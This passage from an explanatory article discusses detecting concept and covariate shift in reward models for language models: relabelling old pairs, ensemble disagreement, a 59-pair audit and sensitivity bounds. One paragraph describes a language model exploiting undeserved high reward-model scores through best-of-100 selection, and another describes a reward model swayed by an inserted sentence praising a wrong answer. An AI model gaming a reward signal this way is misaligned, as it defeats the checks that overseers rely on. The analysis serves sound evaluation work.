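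Cai and colleagues found a similar effect with satellite images. A method that trains a network to form similar internal representations of old and new images reduced the loss from changed inputs. But the loss from a changed relation between the network's features and the labels grew, and the method did no better overall than ordinary training.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers statistical tests for the same distinction, including on text. These tests also need some labels from the new conditions to check whether the relation between input and label has changed. In a 2023 paper that *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites, Namkoong and three other researchers argued that the field needs a language for describing distribution shifts and illustrated it with tabular datasets.

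### Relabelling the old pairs

When two datasets share few inputs, researchers can create overlap by having the new dataset's annotators label pairs from the old one. The table shows what they would find in two idealised cases. Its figures are based on the accuracy of the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels and ignore differences in how hard the labels are to predict.

| Pairs from | Labels from | Accuracy if only the pairs matter | Accuracy if only the annotators matter |
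|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3's annotators | 79% | 79% |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's annotators | 79% | 61% |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3's annotators | 61% | 79% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic's annotators | 61% | 61% |

Ordinary tests of transfer cover only the first and last rows, which are the same in both cases. The second row separates them.

The researchers don't need the reward model for this test, because they can compare the old pairs' new labels directly with the original ones. They need a baseline for noise, as with repeated judgements by one person. Suppose new annotators disagree with the original labels on 34% of 400 old pairs, while a fresh group recruited and instructed like the original annotators disagrees on 22%. The difference of 12 points is nearly four times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. If both groups disagreed on 22%,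 there would be no sign of concept shift, although the test could still miss reversals in a few per cent of pairs.

Relabelling old pairs can miss a disagreement that arises only on the new pairs. Both groups of annotators may want thorough answers to programming questions but disagree about how chatty a reply to a greeting should be. If HelpSteer3 contains no greetings, relabelling its pairs won't reveal this disagreement, so the original annotators should also label some of Anthropic's pairs, as in the third row. This is harder to arrange years later, though GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and a researcher could in principle run the same version again.

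Preference labels depend on the instructions as well as the annotators. Researchers can test whether a difference comes from the instructions by giving half the new annotators the old instructions and the other half the new ones. This matters because a developer can change the instructions, but has to accept or weigh up differences between people.

### What warning signals can detect

Relabelling costs money, so a developer may use unlabelled inputs to check for covariate shift more cheaply. If a classifier can tell last month's prompts from those in the training data, the inputs have changed. The reward model may still do well on the new prompts, since the only difference may be a new date format. And even if the inputs look the same as before, people's preferences may differ, as with the two vacuum robot owners with identical data.

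An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. The members should give similar scores where labels are plentiful but can differ more where labels are scarce. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 small models that differed only in their random seed and found that accuracy varied much more between models in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. A developer needs labels to measure accuracy, but can measure how much the members' scores disagree without any.

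Agreement among ensemble members is weaker evidence than disagreement. Ten tables fitted to the vacuum robot's noise-free daytime labels would be identical, so they would still agree at night, when all of them are out of date. An ensemble can even miss model error. For example, ten straight lines fitted to large samples of daytime labels from the old flat would all score speed 2 far too high.

Some training methods treat agreement between models as a sign of reliability. Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, in which a large model learns from several small ones, beginning with the examples on which they all agree. In one experiment, the small models learned from Anthropic's helpfulness labels and then labelled pairs about harmlessness. If they had all learned to favour detailed answers, they might all have preferred detailed instructions for something dangerous, so their agreement could not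 show which shared preferences still applied. Combining the small models was still useful, as RAVEN beat the best alternative by a reported 33% on preference tasks.

Another check is to reword an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the ranking reverses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose choice changed when the researchers added a sentence calling the wrong answer helpful and safe, and added a warning to the right one. The paper trains a detector on the reward model's internal features to recognise such cases. People's preference stays the same in these cases by definition, so the detector finds model error and would miss a reward model that consistently applies an outdated preference.

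Detecting concept shift takes new labels or knowledge from outside the data. That knowledge can be as ordinary as the vacuum robot's owner knowing that people sleep at night. A developer can also get it by comparing the old and new annotation guidelines. If the old guidelines rewarded detail and the new ones penalize anything over 100 words, some old labels must be out of date. The developer still can't tell how many, since annotators may not follow the guidelines closely.

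### An audit with 59 labels

A small audit can put a limit on how often a reward model picks the wrong answer. The developer draws pairs at random from the new conditions, collects a fresh label for each and counts how often the label disagrees with the reward model's choice. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ pairs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the disagreement rate is 5%, the chance of finding no disagreement in 59 pairs is 0.95 to the power 59, or 4.8%. An audit of 59 pairs with no disagreement therefore excludes a rate above 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 pairs, the chance is 5.1%, which is just too high. Excluding a rate above 1% takes 299 pairs with no disagreement. With one disagreement, the developer needs 93 pairs instead of 59 to exclude a rate above 5%. The developer should fix the number of pairs beforehand, because adding pairs until the result looks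 good would make the stated confidence false.

The audit counts model errors, concept shift and annotator mistakes alike as disagreements. If annotators mislabel 10% of pairs, even a perfect reward model has only a 0.2% chance of agreeing with them on all 59 pairs. A developer can reduce this noise by taking the majority choice of several annotators for each pair, but this also hides disagreements between them.

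The 5% limit applies to the average over the sampled distribution. If one user in 20 writes in Welsh, the reward model could be wrong about every Welsh conversation and the overall error rate would still be 5%. An audit that included six Welsh pairs and found no disagreement would rule out only disagreement rates above 39% for Welsh.

The limit also stops holding if a policy trains against the reward model after the audit. Suppose the reward model gives undeserved top scores to 2% of a language model's answers. A random audit of 59 answers would include none of these answers 30% of the time. If the language model then writes 100 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, 87% of prompts will have at least one such answer among the 100. The audit would have to sample the answers that the language model keeps.

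### Assuming a limit on how far the target moved

When new labels are unavailable, a developer can use a sensitivity analysis to see how much a conclusion depends on the target staying fixed. The developer assumes a limit on how far the target could have moved, calculates the best and worst average reward within that limit, and repeats this for other limits. Liu and colleagues call the assumption that the target has not moved "transportability", meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond to a treatment the same way in both places.

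In the dirtier flat, the vacuum robot earns an average of 1.35 by day when the sensor sets its speed. If no speed's reward changes by more than $\delta$ at night, the night-time average lies between $1.35 - \delta$ and $1.35 + \delta$. If we assume $\delta = 1$, the range is 0.35 to 2.35, so the robot seems worth running at night. But the light sleeper's true average is −2.7, far below this range, because the assumed limit was too small.

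Comparisons between two policies are less sensitive if the policies often act alike, because any change in the reward for a shared action cancels. Let $D$ be the difference in average reward under the old target and $s$ the share of the time in which the policies act differently. The new difference lies between

$$D - 2\delta s \quad\text{and}\quad D + 2\delta s$$

The factor of 2 covers the case where the reward of one policy's action falls while the other's rises. Always moving at speed 1 earns 2 by day, 0.65 more than letting the sensor choose. The sensor picks speed 1 45% of the time, so $s$ is 0.55, and speed 1 is certain to remain the better policy if $\delta$ is below 0.65/1.1, about 0.59. Above that, the order may reverse but doesn't have to. For the light sleeper, always using speed 1 still beats the sensor, by −2 to −2.7, although standing still would be better than either.

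The same calculation works for language models, and the Bradley-Terry formula makes the limit easier to judge. If each answer's reward can move by at most 0.59, the difference between two answers can move by up to 1.18, enough to turn an even split into a 76% preference for one answer. The relabelled pairs give the developer some evidence about whether a change that large is plausible. If new annotators choose an answer 90% of the time where the old ones were evenly split, the difference in reward has moved by about 2.2, so at least one of the two rewards must have moved by about 1.1 or more. A limit of 0.59 would then be too small even for the old pairs, which the developer can check, and rewards on the new pairs could have moved further.
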